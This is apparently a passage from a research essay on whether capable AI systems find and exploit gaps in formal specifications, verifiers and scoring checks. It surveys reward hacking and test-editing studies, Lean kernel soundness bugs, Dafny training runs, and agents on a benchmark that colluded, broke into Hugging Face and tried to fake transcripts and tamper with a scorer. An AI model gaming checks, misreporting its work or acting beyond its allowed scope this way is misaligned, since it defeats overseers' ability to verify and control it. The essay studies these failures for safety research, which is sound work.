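A system with none of these documents can still stumble on a gap. Suppose it tries permitted plans at random and one in 1,000 lies in the gap. The probability that *n* plans include at least one of these is

1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which is about 9.5% for 100 plans and 99.995% for 10,000. A reader may be able to derive such a plan directly, without trying any. If it succeeds half the time, reading is worth about 693 random plans, since that is how many it takes to have an even chance. So reading matters a great deal to a system that gets a few dozen attempts and very little to one that gets a million.

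That model is crude, and its rate of one working plan in 1,000 may be far too high when a gap requires several steps in the right order. If there are five steps and the system guesses each correctly one time in ten, only one plan in 100,000 works, and 10,000 attempts have only a 9.5% chance of finding one. Reading would then be worth about 69,000 random plans.

Real trial and error also isn't random. If the system could tell after each step whether its guess was right, it would need about ten tries per step, or 50 in all. Even a little feedback can help a lot. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that saw the first characters of an expected hash, a kind of digital fingerprint. Instead of carrying out the intended computation, the agent invented an unjustified constant that happened to produce a hash with the same beginning.

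Attempts also have no consequences in the model, whereas a robot that tries thousands of odd plans in a warehouse will break things and attract attention. A gap also counts as soon as the system tries it, although the system has no reason to use that gap again unless doing so scores better than the intended behaviour.

Philipp's paper describes a gap in a specification that was found purely by reading. The project built a checker for proofs that a logical formula has no solution. The specification requires that whenever the checker accepts a proof, the formula really has no solution. Philipp points out that a checker could meet this requirement and still reject valid proofs whenever a hidden trigger is present, because the specification restricts only acceptance. It could also secretly copy its input elsewhere. He built neither version, but argued from the theorem's wording and from what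 the project's other safeguards check. He concludes that only a review of the specification could close the gap.

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), Kiran Gopinathan took a file-compression program that AI agents had written and verified in Lean, removed all theorems, specifications and documentation, and asked a Claude agent to look for bugs. Over about 19 hours, the agent ran the program 105 million times on automatically varied inputs. It found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found two bugs that the proofs did not cover. One was in the part that opens archive files, which nobody had proved anything about. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean proof assumes to be correct.

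A list of what the proofs covered would have narrowed the search to the parts they didn't cover, though finding the bugs would still have taken work. Gopinathan withheld it because he thought an agent that knew the code was verified might give up early. A proof can discourage a search as well as direct it, but the experiment doesn't show which effect is larger because no second agent had the theorems.

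The best available numbers come from ordinary scoring programs, which, like specifications, determine what passes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's o3 on two collections of tasks. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 gamed the scoring in 0.7% of runs on one collection and more than 43 times as often on the other, where it could see the entire scoring function. METR suggests that seeing the function gave o3 the idea of bypassing it and made that easier to do. But the tasks in that collection were also harder, and METR used different supporting software, so nobody knows how much of the difference comes from seeing the function.

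In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, agents couldn't see the grading and rarely attempted exploits. The model with the highest rate attempted them in 5.3% of its trials, and only eight attempts across all models earned any reward, which the researchers then cancelled. This result doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy either, because the grader used its own untouched copy of the files, so tampering would have failed even if the agents had known exactly how the grading worked.

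Leaving the scoring out of the instructions may not keep it secret. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) studies agents that come across a metadata file or a scoring script while exploring their workspace during a normal task. A capable system may end up reading its specification even if nobody gave it a copy.

### Testing plans in advance

A system that has a copy of the specification can also test its plans before it acts, without deriving anything clever, because a formal specification is precise enough for a program to apply. At ten readings a second, the warehouse robot tests a one-minute plan by predicting *r* and *v* at 600 moments and checking each pair against the rule. It can then discard the plans that fail and carry out the best one that passes.

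This moves trial and error from the warehouse into a simulation. Trying 10,000 plans there might take little compute, and if one plan in 1,000 exploits a gap, the robot would almost certainly find one. It wouldn't need to know that the plan went against the intent, because it could just choose the permitted plan that moves the most parcels.

Testing in advance also removes a warning sign. A company can investigate a customer-service agent whose calls the checker keeps blocking. An agent with its own copy of the policy and the same data could run the check privately and submit only calls that will pass, so its log would show no blocked calls.

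The method depends on accurate predictions. The robot has to predict what its sensor will report once the pallets are in place, and if it is wrong, the plan may fail where people can see it. The margins in the proof help here too, because the robot can use them to choose plans that would satisfy the rule even if its predictions were slightly off.

### What an honest system can do with the same documents

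A robot that learns its rule only from refusals wastes effort on forbidden plans. It also can't tell its designers that the rule fails to serve its purpose, because it has never seen the rule. With the specification and the proof, it could report that pallets will hide people from the sensor and that nothing limits the speed of a sliding parcel, before anybody gets hurt. Designers who withhold the documents to make gaps harder to find also lose these reports. AI systems that write programs also benefit from a correct specification.

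Philipp's project relies on this kind of reading. AI agents write all the code and proofs, and other agents review the specifications by looking for counterexamples. The specifications are frozen after review. An agent that finds one unworkable may report the conflict with evidence but may not edit the file to resolve it.

The reviews found defects, some of them in published standards. One standard definition had a misplaced parenthesis, and another, read literally, disagrees with a widely used solver on 12,867 inputs. The project implemented what the standards evidently meant and recorded the differences, which is the opposite of specification gaming. Philipp cautions that almost all the agents used the same model, so a second reviewer may well miss what the first one missed.

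Reporting a defect also had no downside for these agents, because their job was to find defects. The warehouse robot, however, would handle 35 fewer parcels an hour if it reported the pallets.

### Flaws in the tools that check proofs

A system that reads its proof may also learn which verifier accepted it, and the verifier is part of the trusted base. A verifier's most serious flaws are soundness bugs, which let it accept a proof of something false. One is enough to make any statement provable, because every statement follows from a contradiction. A system doesn't need such a bug to exploit a specification gap, but if it found one, it could "prove" that it satisfies a specification it violates. It therefore matters whether current AI can find these bugs.

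AI systems can help find soundness bugs in the software that checks proofs. Stérin reported in March 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with tips from experts, had found seven in Rocq, a proof assistant (a program for writing and checking formal proofs). In July, according to Lean's release notes (2026), Patrick Hulin used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help find one in Lean's kernel, the small core that checks each step of a proof. That bug did not affect the procedure Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs.

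A more serious one followed within days. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof because of a kernel bug (#14576). Lean's developers acknowledge in the release notes that the bug could also get past the recommended procedure.

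The file also passed a week-old version of an independent checker, because of an unrelated bug in that checker. A fix for this second bug had come out a week before anyone reported the first, according to the developers' account, which the forum user skybrian excerpts in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the second bug. Gopinathan reduced the false proof to a short example on 28 July, and the developers had a fix ready an hour after he reported it. They think independent checkers remain useful, because the false proof needed a different bug to pass each of the two checkers, but that people have to keep both up to date.

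Neither Stérin's bugs nor Kumar's disproof shows an AI system gaming its own constraint, though the cases do show that current models have the skill to do so. Stérin's experiment was a search for bugs, and Kumar knew what he was publishing. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post by two specialists named Max and Thomas, explains that Kumar used the bug playfully in the launch of his company, which relies on a different, verified proof checker. OpenAI has also reported soundness bugs in Lean, and Max says it is unclear whether its researchers found all of them on purpose or whether some surfaced when models cheated in training.

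Other tools have similar problems. Philipp's project compared existing software with its own verified checkers and other independent references, and found soundness defects in three proof checkers and five solvers. Within three days, the maintainers of two of the solvers had fixed most of the defects he reported to them.

The flaw can also be outside the kernel. The security company Trail of Bits found a mistake in how Lean handles pieces of text while testing a new code review method with GPT-5.6. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking an absurdly short proof of that theorem as correct, although the kernel has no soundness bug in this case.

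The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with Claude in November 2026 consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that no human can check that much, so confidence in the result comes from Lean's checker, the kernel. Versions of the kernel exist in several programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another.

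Max and Thomas have bet $256 on whether an AI system will successfully exploit this dependence. Max wins if, within a year of their post, someone publishes a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes the recommended procedure and survives at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean programmers. He expects this because companies train models to get proofs past Lean, and models trained that way tend to cheat. Thomas also expects cheating, and more soundness bugs, but thinks experts would notice. Kumar's disproof supports him on that point, because anyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could see that something was wrong, and just writing out the offending definition as ordinary source code produces an error.

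Thomas worries more about a small trick inside a very large proof, and 17 million lines leave plenty of room for one. He also concedes that his analysis barely addresses the case of a subtly misstated theorem. The proof would then be valid, so inspecting it would reveal no tampering.

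## Would a capable system go looking for such gaps?

Current systems can find bugs when asked, but that doesn't mean one would be inclined to search its own specification for gaps unprompted.

### Selection, search and restraint

The warehouse robot may stack pallets in front of its sensor without knowing what it is doing. In *blind selection*, training favours behaviour that exploits the gap, even though the robot doesn't understand it. Suppose the robot places pallets at random while it learns, and in 1% of its shifts they happen to hide people from the sensor. In those shifts it moves 95 parcels an hour instead of 60. If each round of training makes a behaviour more or less common in proportion to its score, the odds of a shift with a blocked sensor grow by a factor of 95/60, or about 1.58, in each round. They start at 1 to 99, are even after ten rounds, and reach 99 to 1 after twenty.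 Real training algorithms use other formulas but also make higher-scoring behaviour more common.

In *deliberate search*, the robot uses its rule and its score to search the permitted plans for a better one. It may never have stacked a pallet before. The alternative is *restraint*, in which the robot finds that stacking pallets would raise its output but keeps working slowly or tells somebody.

Moving the sensor to the ceiling could show whether the robot is acting from habit or searching for gaps. A robot acting from habit would probably keep stacking pallets, because training rewarded that. A searching robot would stop, since the pallets no longer hide anyone, and would look for a way around the sensor in its new position. The searching robot is also the one that would benefit from a copy of the proof. However, if training rewards many different loopholes, it may strengthen a habit of searching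 for them.

### Why search might be the default

A system can search for such gaps deliberately without wanting to cheat. For a planner that maximises parcels under the speed rule, hiding people from the sensor improves the score just as a shorter route between shelves does. The planner could exclude plans that hide people only if something marked them as different, and neither the score nor the rule does.

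Searching hard can also be worthwhile. The pallets are worth 35 extra parcels an hour. Suppose the robot estimates a 1% chance of finding a trick that good, but expects to work under the same rule for 1,000 hours. The search is worth 0.01 × 35 × 1,000 = 350 parcels on average, equal to nearly six hours of careful work. A longer deployment under a fixed specification raises that value, and a more capable system needs less time to search.

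Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko is an early example of search under written rules. Lenat used it in the early 1980s to design fleets for a naval war-game tournament. The rules required each fleet to keep a minimum tonnage back as fuel tenders. Eurisko's heuristics suggested using warships for this, since the rules explicitly allowed them to swap places with damaged ships at the front. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, but by Lenat's account the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. One new trick was a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility.

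The argument works for a system that maximises a score which leaves out the intent, but it is weaker for a system that stops at the first plan that is good enough. Given a quota of 60 parcels an hour, a robot of the second kind would work carefully and look no further. If the quota were 70, no careful plan would meet it, and the robot would have to miss it, report the problem or try something else. Most of the experiments below likewise set tasks that a system can't complete honestly.

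### Learning the point of a rule

In one reply, Stuart Armstrong suggests that a system could learn what its patches have in common. In his example, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase. Its programmers forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, then a red one, and they add a patch each time. From these examples, the robot should learn not to break vases at all. Armstrong hopes such learning could go much further, so that a system with enough patches about other matters would infer that it mustn't imprison small children.

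The inference seems easy for current language models. Given the warehouse rules about arm speed, blocked sensors and sliding parcels, most could presumably say that the designers don't want anyone to get hit. That guess would also apply to the second machine, which no rule mentions.

But the examples fit more than one lesson. Designers patch only what they notice, so every patch fits both "don't endanger people" and "don't endanger people where the designers will notice". Preferring the simpler lesson helps with the vases, since "vase" is a simpler idea than "white vase", but it may not help here, because "whatever gets patched" may be simpler than "whatever hurts people". Armstrong himself asks how to keep the system from just learning to manipulate the human.

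A system can also understand the point of a rule and ignore it. Armstrong's method would give the robot a better description of *I*, the behaviours that respect the intent, but the robot would still be scored on the number of parcels. The designers would also have to make the inferred rule binding, and they would have no proof that the robot follows it, because the theorem covers only the written specification.

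Another reply is that a well-trained system would have no reason to search. If its developers have trained it to follow the spirit of its instructions, it will judge a plan that endangers people to be a bad one, however many parcels the plan moves. In terms of the selection condition, its *u* ranks every behaviour outside *I* below the best behaviour inside *I*. The system then has no reason to exploit the gap, however large it is.

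That is logically sound, but it assumes that training can produce such a system. Training also relies on scores, and a score that rewards passing a flawed check trains a system to game the check. If the reply is right, such a system should stop gaming a check once it knows what people want. It should keep to that through a long task, accept an honest failure, and admit to a shortcut when asked.

### Tests that contradict the task

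In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tested what coding agents do when the written task and the automatic tests disagree. They took 349 repair jobs on real Python projects and 103 programming puzzles, and altered the tests so that no correct program could pass. They changed one expected answer in the "one-off" versions and added a second test that contradicted an existing one in the "conflicting" versions. In the main experiments, they told the models not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass violates the instructions.

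Here the tests are the specification, and the description is the intent. No program satisfies both, so *S* ∩ *I* is empty and every program that passes the tests is in the gap. This is the extreme case of an overly strict rule, because any program that follows the description fails the tests.

Under those instructions, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off repair jobs and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. Some models edited the tests. Others obeyed the ban on editing but wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer, or that counted how often a function had run and changed its output accordingly. When a test required one value to equal two different strings, GPT-5 wrote a class that counts as equal to any string.

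More capable models generally cheated more, which fits the idea that capability enlarges *F*, the set of behaviours a system can discover. The models also cheated more often on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard tasks, perhaps because finding a shortcut also requires some understanding of the code. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Sonnet 3.7, so capability can't be the whole explanation.

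Instructions made a large difference on the conflicting puzzles. GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% of the time when told to stop at a flawed test rather than tailor its code to it. OpenAI's o3 fell from more than 85% to 33%. The loosest wording also asked for a program that passes all tests, so a model that cheated to pass them was following part of its instructions. But GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time when Zhong and colleagues dropped that request. Strict wording helped much less on the conflicting repair jobs, where GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, compared with 66% under a looser prompt.

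Letting the models end the job by flagging it for a person worked better there. GPT-5's rate on the conflicting repair jobs fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Apparently GPT-5 and o3 could often tell that something was wrong with the task, and they reported it when reporting was an accepted way to finish. Their restraint depended on the set-up, since the intent of the task was the same with or without the flag.

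It is often unclear whether a model knew that it was cheating. In one task, the description called for code that uses new parameter names in place of outdated ones, but the altered test required the old name's value when both were present. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that passed the test and justified it as backward compatibility. Another Claude model, acting as a monitor, accepted the justification. Zhong and colleagues can't say whether Opus 4.1 made it up to get the code accepted or had misunderstood the task.

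A more recent figure is higher but hard to interpret. In *SpecGuard*, a paper on detecting such conflicts before an agent starts work, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) report that GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on 81% of the repair jobs. They don't explain how they ran that test, so we can't tell whether the model had strict instructions or a way to report the conflict. The figure doesn't establish that cheating has become more common since GPT-5, but it doesn't suggest that the problem has gone away either.

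Biyani and Dvijotham also show the harm such a shortcut can do. In one task, an agent had to preserve a defence against session fixation, an attack in which an intruder gets a victim to log in under a session identifier the intruder already knows. The defence resets the identifier. With an altered test in place, the agent deleted the line that does this and reported that all tests passed.

How people describe a task can determine whether a model considers such shortcuts. Malmqvist (2025), in *Winning at All Cost*, described to three older models a game of noughts and crosses they were bound to lose, and listed the files controlling it and a command for editing them. Without a system prompt, the models never chose to edit a file. When the prompt told them that they always find a creative way to win, they chose to edit one 77.3% of the time. When it told them never to consider a losing move,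 they quit the game in 51% to 66% of cases, which avoids defeat without doing what the prompt intended. Each model gave a single answer about an imaginary computer, and the edit command was on its list of available actions, so a model could reasonably have treated editing as allowed.

### Cheating when honest work would do

A model given an impossible task can only fail or cheat, so such tasks exaggerate the temptation to cheat in ordinary work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to find a hidden string, called a flag, in a simulated computer system. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, these tasks have clear rules and a defined path to the solution, yet all five models tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to get around the rules. The rate for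 GPT-5.4 was 14.1%. That is well below the rates for the impossible repair jobs, as the selection condition would suggest, but the models and tasks differ too much for a proper comparison.

The institute also found that models often didn't reason about their cheating in the text they write while working, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Frontier model evaluations show they cheat* (2026). This fits equally well with blind selection, which would make the shortcut a habit that needs no deliberation, and with a search that the model doesn't write down. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that the models, when asked afterwards, said less than half the time that what they had done was wrong. A system that follows the spirit of its instructions would be expected to own up, so the models did badly on this prediction too.

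### Agents that studied their scorer

The clearest evidence of deliberate search comes from OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, in July 2026. They were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to capture a flag by exploiting one specified flaw in a program. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents were trying to achieve.

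Agents given impossible tasks in the ExploitGym benchmark found a way to exchange messages, and within hours they had worked out how the benchmark generates its flags, which let them compute the correct answer to any task. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that a second check would use their transcripts to disqualify any agent that had not used the specified flaw. OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the agents could have received full marks just by submitting the flags.

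Instead, the agents spent the next few days trying to defeat it. They worked on swapping the target programs for easier ones, faking the record of their commands, and tampering with the scorer. They broke into Hugging Face, hoping to find other ExploitGym runs that would reveal how the scorer worked. METR concludes that this mattered more to them than finding legitimate solutions, which many agents were already confident did not exist.

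These agents went looking for the rule that constrained them. Reading that the check was strict led them to avoid the easy cheat and target the check itself. But no comparison group worked without the paper, so nobody knows what the agents would have done otherwise. Most likely they would have submitted the flags.

The agents wanted more than high scores for themselves. Some ran experiments that risked ruining their own tasks to get information for the others. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for some hours before the attack quickly joined it. They recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but thought the results would be widely useful and tended to help their peers. One agent judged the attack malicious and stayed out. The agents that considered falsifying transcripts wanted to fool the automatic scorer, not people, at least in the cases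 METR saw.

METR inferred the agents' motives largely from their written reasoning. Its investigators had six days on site and left much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that about 5% of the agents ran on. They couldn't question the internal model behind the other 95%. The agreed scope did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so how much of this search was itself a product of blind selection is unknown.

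### Restraint depends on training

Anthropic published a similar assessment of its own models in September 2026, after Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises that were supposed to be simulations. It found that the models pursued the task recklessly and that their reasoning was biased in favour of carrying on, but it found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempts to evade oversight. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 clearly acknowledged in only 1% of its steps the evidence that it was on the real internet. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same evidence piece by piece, judged 79% of it to come from real systems.

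One follow-up experiment tested how well a system keeps to the spirit of its instructions in a long task. Anthropic's researchers restarted the model just before harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, but 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. So the model could recognise and respect the limit, but often failed to do so after a few more steps of its own work.

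Anthropic also measured such reasoning in training, using an automatic classifier to find episodes in which a model recognised a constraint, argued its way to a convenient conclusion and acted against the constraint. The classifier flagged 1.7% to 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes, depending on the stage of training. In 42.1% of the flagged episodes, the model argued that the tests wouldn't check. In 12.7% of them, or about two to four of every thousand episodes overall, the model had found a loophole, deciding for instance that a shortcut within the letter of the rules was acceptable.

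This is probably the most direct measurement of the behaviour, and the rate is low. But it excludes shortcuts a model took without writing down a justification, and the many episodes that offered no loophole lower the rate. The share of flagged episodes did not rise during training in any of the five models Anthropic compared, so training did not seem to favour this kind of reasoning.

Other training did favour looking for such gaps. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of eight production models attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that encourage cheating attacked in 38% of runs. Training can also discourage this behaviour. Some of Anthropic's training tasks are impossible, and reward the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic trained a half-trained version of Mythos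 5 further with extra tasks of this sort, and compared the result with the released Mythos 5, which came from the same half-trained version. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the half-trained version averaged about 5.2, the released model 4.1 and the model with the extra tasks 2.8.

These results count against the idea that any sufficiently capable system will search for gaps. What a system does with a gap depends heavily on what its developers have rewarded, and Anthropic's later models generally did better than Mythos 5 in its simulations. The results also count against relying on systems to follow the spirit of their instructions, because the figure was 2.8 rather than 1 and Anthropic's tests before release had failed to predict the incidents. The simulations also have a weakness, since a model in one may correctly conclude that it is in a simulation.

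### From tests to proofs

Much of the cheating in these studies would fail against a formal specification. A test checks a few inputs, so a program can recognise them and return the expected answers. The specification of the search routine covers lists of any length, so a program that recognised only a few of them would not verify. Editing the tests would also fail if the model couldn't change the specification or the verifier. On the conflicting repair jobs in ImpossibleBench, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, an open model, edited the tests in more than 79% of the cases where they cheated. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. The class that counts as equal to any string is closer to a true specification gap, because it leaves the test unchanged and exploits what "equal" means in Python.

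The pressure to search for gaps carries over better. A safety specification can prevent an honest system from doing its job, as it did for Sankar and colleagues' agents when they were only allowed to read records. Such an agent's situation resembles the one in ImpossibleBench, since it can't complete its task within the rules and the checker will pass anything the policy doesn't cover. And when developers reward a model for getting past a formal verifier, training can favor outputs that exploit gaps in the specification, even if the model never looks for them.

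It is harder to say whether seeing a proof makes a system more inclined to search. Zhong and colleagues came closest to studying this by varying the models' access to the tests. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating on the repair jobs almost to zero, but also made the models worse at the original, solvable jobs. Letting the models read the tests but not change them restored that performance, but also made some cheating possible again, including code written for particular tests.

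That result is about ability more than inclination. A model that can't see the altered test can't know that it conflicts with the description, and could pass only by guessing the wrong answer the test requires. I found no experiment that shows a formal specification or safety proof to some agents and hides it from others, although one may exist. The ExploitGym agents are the best evidence that reading about a constraint can redirect an agent's search, but they had read about an ordinary scoring check that OpenAI wasn't using.

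## What have AI systems done when rewarded for passing a formal verifier?

Two 2026 studies trained language models by rewarding them for passing a formal verifier. Such a verifier rejects code written only for particular test inputs, but it can accept code that exploits a weak specification.

### Training on weak specifications

For the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), Tan trained an open model with 7 billion parameters to write verified Dafny programs. Each task consisted of an English description, a formal specification and an empty method to fill in. Tan trained the model on 618 tasks and held back another 265 for validation.

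The model wrote eight answers to each training task, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. An answer earned 1 if it compiled and verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. It also earned 0 if it changed the preconditions or postconditions, or used a command that makes Dafny accept something unproved.

Mean reward on the validation tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. This isn't quite a pass rate, because of the partial credit. If a fraction *p* of the answers verified, the others earned at most 0.1 each, so

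*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) ≥ 0.581,

which puts *p* between 53.4% and 58.1%. A small model that had verified almost nothing now seemed able to write correct programs for more than half of the tasks it had never seen.

Tan then read the answers to five validation tasks that the software had logged throughout training. They had become short, and they settled into repeated templates. One of the tasks, Cowbell Packing, supplies two numbers and a list, and its only postcondition was

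*result* ≥ 0.

The model's program set the result to 0 and stopped. That satisfies the specification for every input and solves nothing.

A correct packing program would presumably have satisfied the same postcondition and earned the same reward, so the two programs tie under the selection condition. Training probably settled on the constant because it is much easier to get right. If attempts at a correct program verify one time in twenty, their average reward is at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145, while the constant earns 1 every time. Training could then favour the constant through blind selection alone.

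In the second example the specification contained the answer. The task asked for the remaining area of a farm with sides *a* and *b*, and the specification defined a helper function,

RemainingFarmArea(*a*, *b*) = *ab* − *a* − *b* + 1,

and required the result to equal it. The model's program called the helper and returned its value.

Tan classes both examples as "specification hacking", but the packing program is the clearer case of a specification gap because it gives wrong answers. The farm program gives the right area if the helper's formula is right, so it would satisfy anyone who wanted to know the area. It defeats only the purpose of the training, which was to teach the model to work out algorithms for itself.

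The reward was also weak because code earned 0.1 just for compiling, so the model could collect a little reward from well-formed templates that proved nothing.

### Removing the weak tasks

To address this, Tan filtered the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 rated all 2,334 Dafny tasks in a larger benchmark for how faithful the specification was to the English description, how much of the solution it gave away, and how hard the task was. Tan kept the 1,149 with acceptable ratings, including only 196 of the 677 that came from programming puzzles, the kind used in the first run. The filter also dropped tasks that were too easy, so these figures don't measure how many specifications were weak.

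A new run on the filtered tasks went much worse. Mean reward on held-out tasks started at 0.003, peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097.

Part of the explanation may lie in the training method, which learns from differences within a group of answers. With a pass-or-fail reward, a group of eight teaches the model nothing if all eight pass or all eight fail. If each answer passes with probability *p*, the probability of a mixed group is

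1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸.

This is about 57% for a task with a loophole that the model hits one time in ten, and 0.8% for a hard task that it solves one time in a thousand. A model trained on a mixture of the two would therefore learn mostly from the loopholes. Removing them makes the reward more faithful but, as Tan notes, also much sparser.

Five tasks are less than 2% of the validation set, so nobody knows how much of the 0.581 came from weak specifications. The second run also used different kinds of tasks and a different output format, so its lower rewards can't be attributed to filtering alone.

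A third run changed even more by using a 30-billion-parameter model, allowing up to four attempts at each task, and showing the model the verifier's error messages between attempts. After training, the model passed the verifier on 31.1% of the held-out tasks. The thesis's abstract describes this as an improvement from 9.7%, but that figure is the smaller model's mean reward for a single attempt, including partial credit. The larger model started at 5.4%. The error messages also helped less than one might expect, since 87 of the 90 successes in the validation logs came on the first attempt.

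### An audit that outranks the verifier

Tan's reward already gave no credit for altered specifications. Ma and colleagues, who wrote the search routine, made this kind of protection central to their design. They were worried about two ways a model could pass verification without solving the problem. It can change the specification, for example by weakening a postcondition until it is trivially true, or it can keep the specification and insert an assumption that the verifier accepts without proof.

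Their audit has a separate check for each:

- The *specification check* extracts the specification from the submitted program and compares it, clause by clause, with the original. Reformatting is fine, but weakening or dropping a postcondition is not, and neither is adding a precondition that excludes difficult inputs.
- The *proof check* searches the program for constructs that make the verifier accept something without proof, such as unchecked assumptions and new axioms. It ignores any that were in the task to begin with.

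The specification check compares each specification with a known correct answer. The proof check relies on a list of forbidden constructs, so it can miss exploits that use constructs not on the list.

The score of a submission is

*s* = Ω − *a* − 3*c* + 2*v*.

Here *a* is 1 if the specification check fails, *c* is 1 if the proof check fails, and *v* is 1 if the program verifies and passes both checks. Otherwise each is 0. Ω, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much of the required proof the program completes. For each category of proof obligation, one takes the fraction that the verifier could prove, and Ω is a weighted average of these fractions. In the tasks where the model writes both code and proof, postconditions have weight 1 and safety conditions, such as staying inside an array, have weight 0.5. A program that proves two of three postconditions and all its safety conditions gets

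Ω = (1 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5 ≈ 0.78,

if the task has no other obligations. The environment counts the obligations before the model starts, so a model can't improve its score by giving itself easy things to prove.

The formula produces this ranking:

| What the model does | Score |
|---|---|
| Verifies the program with the specification intact | 2 to 3 |
| Makes an honest but incomplete attempt | 0 to 1 |
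| Verifies the program after altering the specification | −1 to 0 |
| Submits nothing | −1.5 |
| Fails the proof check | −2 or less |

Subtracting 1 when a program alters the specification removes the advantage of altering it. This ranks a program that verifies below one that doesn't. If the only penalty were losing the bonus of 2, a program with a trivial postcondition could still have an Ω of 1 because it has little left to prove, while an honest attempt at the real problem might reach 0.6. Training would then favour the altered specification.

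Partial credit also matters. Ma and colleagues gave a 35-billion-parameter model the specifications from DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs, and had it write the code and the proofs. With partial credit, the model went from verifying 66.1% of the held-out tasks (82 of 124) before training to 93.5% (116 of 124) at its best checkpoint. An otherwise identical run with a pass-or-fail reward reached 71.0%. The 93.5% includes help from a second model trained only to write proof annotations. Without that help, the best result was 88.7%.

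### How often the models cheated

Before training, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on model size. The failure rate fell in every DafnyBench run, almost to zero for the 35-billion-parameter model. On SWE-Proof, a second benchmark, the same model's failure rate on code generation ended at 0.4%.

These numbers can't show what the audit achieved, because Ma and colleagues don't report a run without it. Even the pass-or-fail run rewarded only programs that verified soundly. The natural comparison would be to train the same model with the same reward but no audit, and see whether altered specifications became more common. An increase seems likely, because the model would get a bonus for verification and no penalty for cheating.

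Not all of the early failures were cheating. In one logged episode, the model had to add proof annotations to a program that picks the even numbers out of a list. Its first submission failed the audit because it had rewritten a "for" loop as a "while" loop, which looks more like carelessness than deceit. Its third submission was practically empty. The verifier reported success because there was nothing to prove, but the audit scored the submission −0.6. On the next turn, the model restored the original program, added the annotations and earned the full 3 points.

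Another episode looks more deliberate. A method received two whole numbers *x* and *y* at least 3 apart, and had to return a whole number *z* with

*x* < *z*² < *y*.

No program can always do this. If *x* is 4 and *y* is 8, *z*² would have to be 5, 6 or 7, none of which is a square. The model worked this out, then wrote "assume false" in the method body, which lets Dafny prove anything, and added a comment explaining that the specification couldn't be met. The verifier reported success, so a reward based on it alone would have been 3 points, but the submission failed both checks and scored −3.

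On its next turn, the model reread what it called the forbidden list. It noted that the list named "assume false" and considered whether an ordinary assumption might be allowed, though it also reasoned that this would generally count as unsound. It ran out of space before it submitted anything. This was early in training, and the task had no honest solution, as in the impossible coding tasks of Zhong and colleagues. Still, the model read a description of the check that constrained it and looked for wording that the description left out. The comment in its code suggests that it wasn't trying to hide anything.

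### Altering a specification and exploiting a weak one

The audit would have caught nothing in Tan's packing example. Suppose that a task asks for a program that sorts a list, and that its only postcondition is that the output is in order. The author forgot to say that the output must contain the same elements as the input. Four submissions could all get past the verifier:

| Submission | Verifier | Specification check | Proof check | Sorts the list? |
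|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the postcondition with "true" and returns the list as it came | accepts | fails | passes | no |
| Returns the list as it came and tells the verifier to assume that it is in order | accepts | passes | fails | no |
| Returns an empty list | accepts | passes | passes | no |
| Sorts the list and proves that the output is in order | accepts | passes | passes | yes |

A program can detect the first two submissions because one changes a clause and the other contains a forbidden construct. The empty list breaks no rule, so it gets the same marks as the correct program. Telling them apart requires comparing the specification with what its author wanted, which nobody has written down in a form that a verifier can use.

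Neither a better list of forbidden constructs nor a larger penalty helps with this. Tan's filters for altered specifications were active throughout the first run, yet the constant 0 still received full reward.

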